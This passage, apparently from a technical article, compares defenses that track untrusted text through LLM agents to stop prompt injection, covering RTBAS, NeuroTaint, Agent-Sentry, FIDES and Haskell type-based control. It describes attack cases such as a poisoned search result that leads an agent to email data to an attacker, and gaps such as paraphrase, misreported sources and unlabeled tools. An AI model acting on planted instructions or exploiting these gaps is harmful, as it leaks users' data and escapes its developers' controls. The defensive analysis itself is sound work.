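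Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that reads the history and picks out the relevant parts. The other uses attention scores from a small open model, OPT-125m, to predict what a much larger model relied on. The scores alone are a rough guide. Between 74% and 86% of them fell below 0.2 for text that a tool call didn't depend on, but so did some of the scores for text that it did depend on: 14% when GPT-4o ran the agent and 44% when Claude did. With Claude, a simple cutoff at 0.2 would therefore miss nearly half of the real dependencies. A network trained on more detailed attention data was right on 81% of test cases.

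Those errors did little harm on AgentDojo. RTBAS stopped all the attacks that violated its policies and completed about 2% fewer tasks under attack. In a separate test of accidental leaks, in all but one task it ran the same calls without confirmation as a perfect screener would have.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) deals with paraphrase more directly. Its system, NeuroTaint, reads an agent's log after a run and looks for paths from untrusted sources to dangerous tools. It uses embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) to compare a tool's arguments with earlier untrusted text, so it can match a report to a hostile web page even if the two share no exact phrase. If it finds no match, it replaces the untrusted text with something neutral and tests whether the agent would still have made the call. It also stores labels with the agent's memories, to follow text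 that the agent saves in one session and uses in another days later.

On Cai and colleagues' own benchmark of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint missed 6.5% of the real flows, and 7.9% of its alerts were false. Its F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms, was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

That comparison is probably unfair to FIDES. In one of Cai and colleagues' examples, a poisoned search result makes the agent send its research to an attacker's address, and they say FIDES misses this because no text was copied into the choice of tool. But under Costa and colleagues' rules, a planner that has read the search result has an untrusted context, and a policy on outgoing data would block the call. The version of FIDES that Cai and colleagues describe seems to check only whether a known source leads to a known sink. They are right that path labels also flag harmless research, which is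 over-tainting. NeuroTaint's main limitation is that it audits after the run, too late to stop the email.

Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, make decisions during the run, based on how the agent has behaved before. For each argument of a tool call, the agent itself has to report where the value came from and whether it copied, derived or generated it. Agent-Sentry then checks the call in up to three stages:

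1. A classifier trained on earlier harmless and attacked runs looks at the order of calls and the reported sources. It settled 96.1% of decisions in the main test.
2. If the classifier is unsure, the system compares recipients, account numbers and similar values with a list from earlier harmless runs.
3. A language model judges whatever is left against the user's request.

An agent under an attacker's influence may report the wrong source for a value, so Agent-Sentry searches the untrusted text for each value. For example, it catches an account number that the agent attributed to the user if the exact number appears in an email. The search can't detect paraphrases, so for those the system has to rely on the agent's report and the other signals.

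In a benchmark built by Sequeira and colleagues, who also built Agent-Sentry, the system stopped 96.8% of attacks and let 96.4% of harmless runs finish. At those rates, if one run in a thousand contained an attack, it would stop about 37 harmless runs for every attack it caught. The results were worst for the GitHub and shopping agents, which often have good reason to use values from strangers' text. A help desk agent would have the same difficulty. Sequeira and colleagues concede that the system won't reliably stop a fake invoice that looks just like a real one. They also wrote many of the benchmark's requests so that the user supplies at least one sensitive value directly. They consider this more realistic than AgentDojo's requests, but it also makes attacks easier to spot.

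### Putting the label in the type

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) applies the idea behind Google's safe types to agents, without estimating anything. The model acts by writing a program in Haskell, a language whose types also record what effects a program may have, such as writing files. Before a program runs, a type checker rejects it if it breaks the policy, and the model then gets the error message and tries again.

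In their example, an agent compiles a bibliography, and every entry must come from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In simplified form, the programmer supplies two functions with these types:

```haskell
fetchEntry  :: DOI -> BibIO (Trusted Entry)
appendEntry :: Trusted Entry -> BibIO ()
```

Only the library can create a `Trusted` value, so the agent can get one only by fetching an entry from DBLP. The agent can sort and filter entries, but it can't write one that the model has invented or paraphrased to the file, because that entry would have the wrong type. `BibIO` limits the program to the library's own operations, which rules out Haskell's ordinary function for writing files.

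Hostile text can still reach the model, because an agent can put a search result, including any instruction planted in it, into a second agent's prompt. The second agent's program has to pass the same type check, so a successful injection could make that agent choose the wrong papers but couldn't make it delete files or add a forged entry.

Zhou and colleagues report that their system completes more AgentDojo tasks than CaMeL. For policies that the types express, the type checker has no misses in the usual sense, provided the library's types are correct. The approach also covers the developer's own code if that code is in Haskell, but this requirement is a real obstacle for teams that build agents in Python.

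### Who says which sources are untrusted

All these systems need to know where untrusted text comes in, and most leave that to a person.

| System | Who labels the sources | What happens to a source that nobody labeled |
|---|---|---|
| FIDES in Agent Framework | The tool's developer | Microsoft's descriptions conflict |
| RTBAS | The agent's developer | It counts as trusted and public |
| NeuroTaint | Its designers, for common tools; its users, for the rest | The audit doesn't trace it |
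| Agent-Sentry | Whoever sorts the tools into trusted and untrusted | Its text counts as trusted |
| Language-Based Agent Control | The programmer, through types | In the bibliography example, it can't enter the file |

Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that supplying labels and policies will probably be a burden on developers. Sequeira and colleagues claim that their approach needs no handwritten policies or label vocabulary, but it depends on a fixed list of the tools that return text from strangers. If someone leaves the ticket search off that list, the classifier learns to treat an address from a ticket like one from the company's contacts. A better estimate of how taint spreads can't fix this, because the ticket text never had a taint label. The classifier also needs recorded runs of successful attacks to learn from. Making one decision per tool is less work than writing a policy function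 per tool, as in CaMeL, but inference hasn't removed the burden.

One label per tool also works badly for the help desk. Its search tool returns colleagues' notes along with strangers' tickets, so the tool has to be labeled untrusted, and the notes are then treated as untrusted too.

A few proposals infer the source label. Costa and colleagues mention that a system could run an untrusted document through an injection detector and upgrade it to trusted if it passes, but they warn against relying too heavily on such detectors. A label set this way would be only as reliable as the detector, and an attacker could try new wordings until one got through.

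Microsoft suggests deriving labels from MCP annotations instead. Results from open-world tools would be untrusted, and results from tools that require a login would be private. This takes no extra work where annotations exist, and omitting openWorldHint is safe because MCP treats the tool as open-world by default. But a developer may well mark a ticket search tool as closed-world, and tickets written by strangers would then not be labeled untrusted. For servers without built-in labels, Microsoft's experimental gateway takes more work, because each tool needs a description of its output's structure, a function that computes the output's labels, and a policy.

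GitHub has the most practical version so far. Its MCP server can label files and issues as untrusted if their repository is public and trusted if it is private. GitHub already records which repositories are public, so the agent's developer and the repository's owner don't have to do anything except turn the feature on. The rule wrongly labels a customer's email as trusted when an employee copies it into an issue in a private repository.
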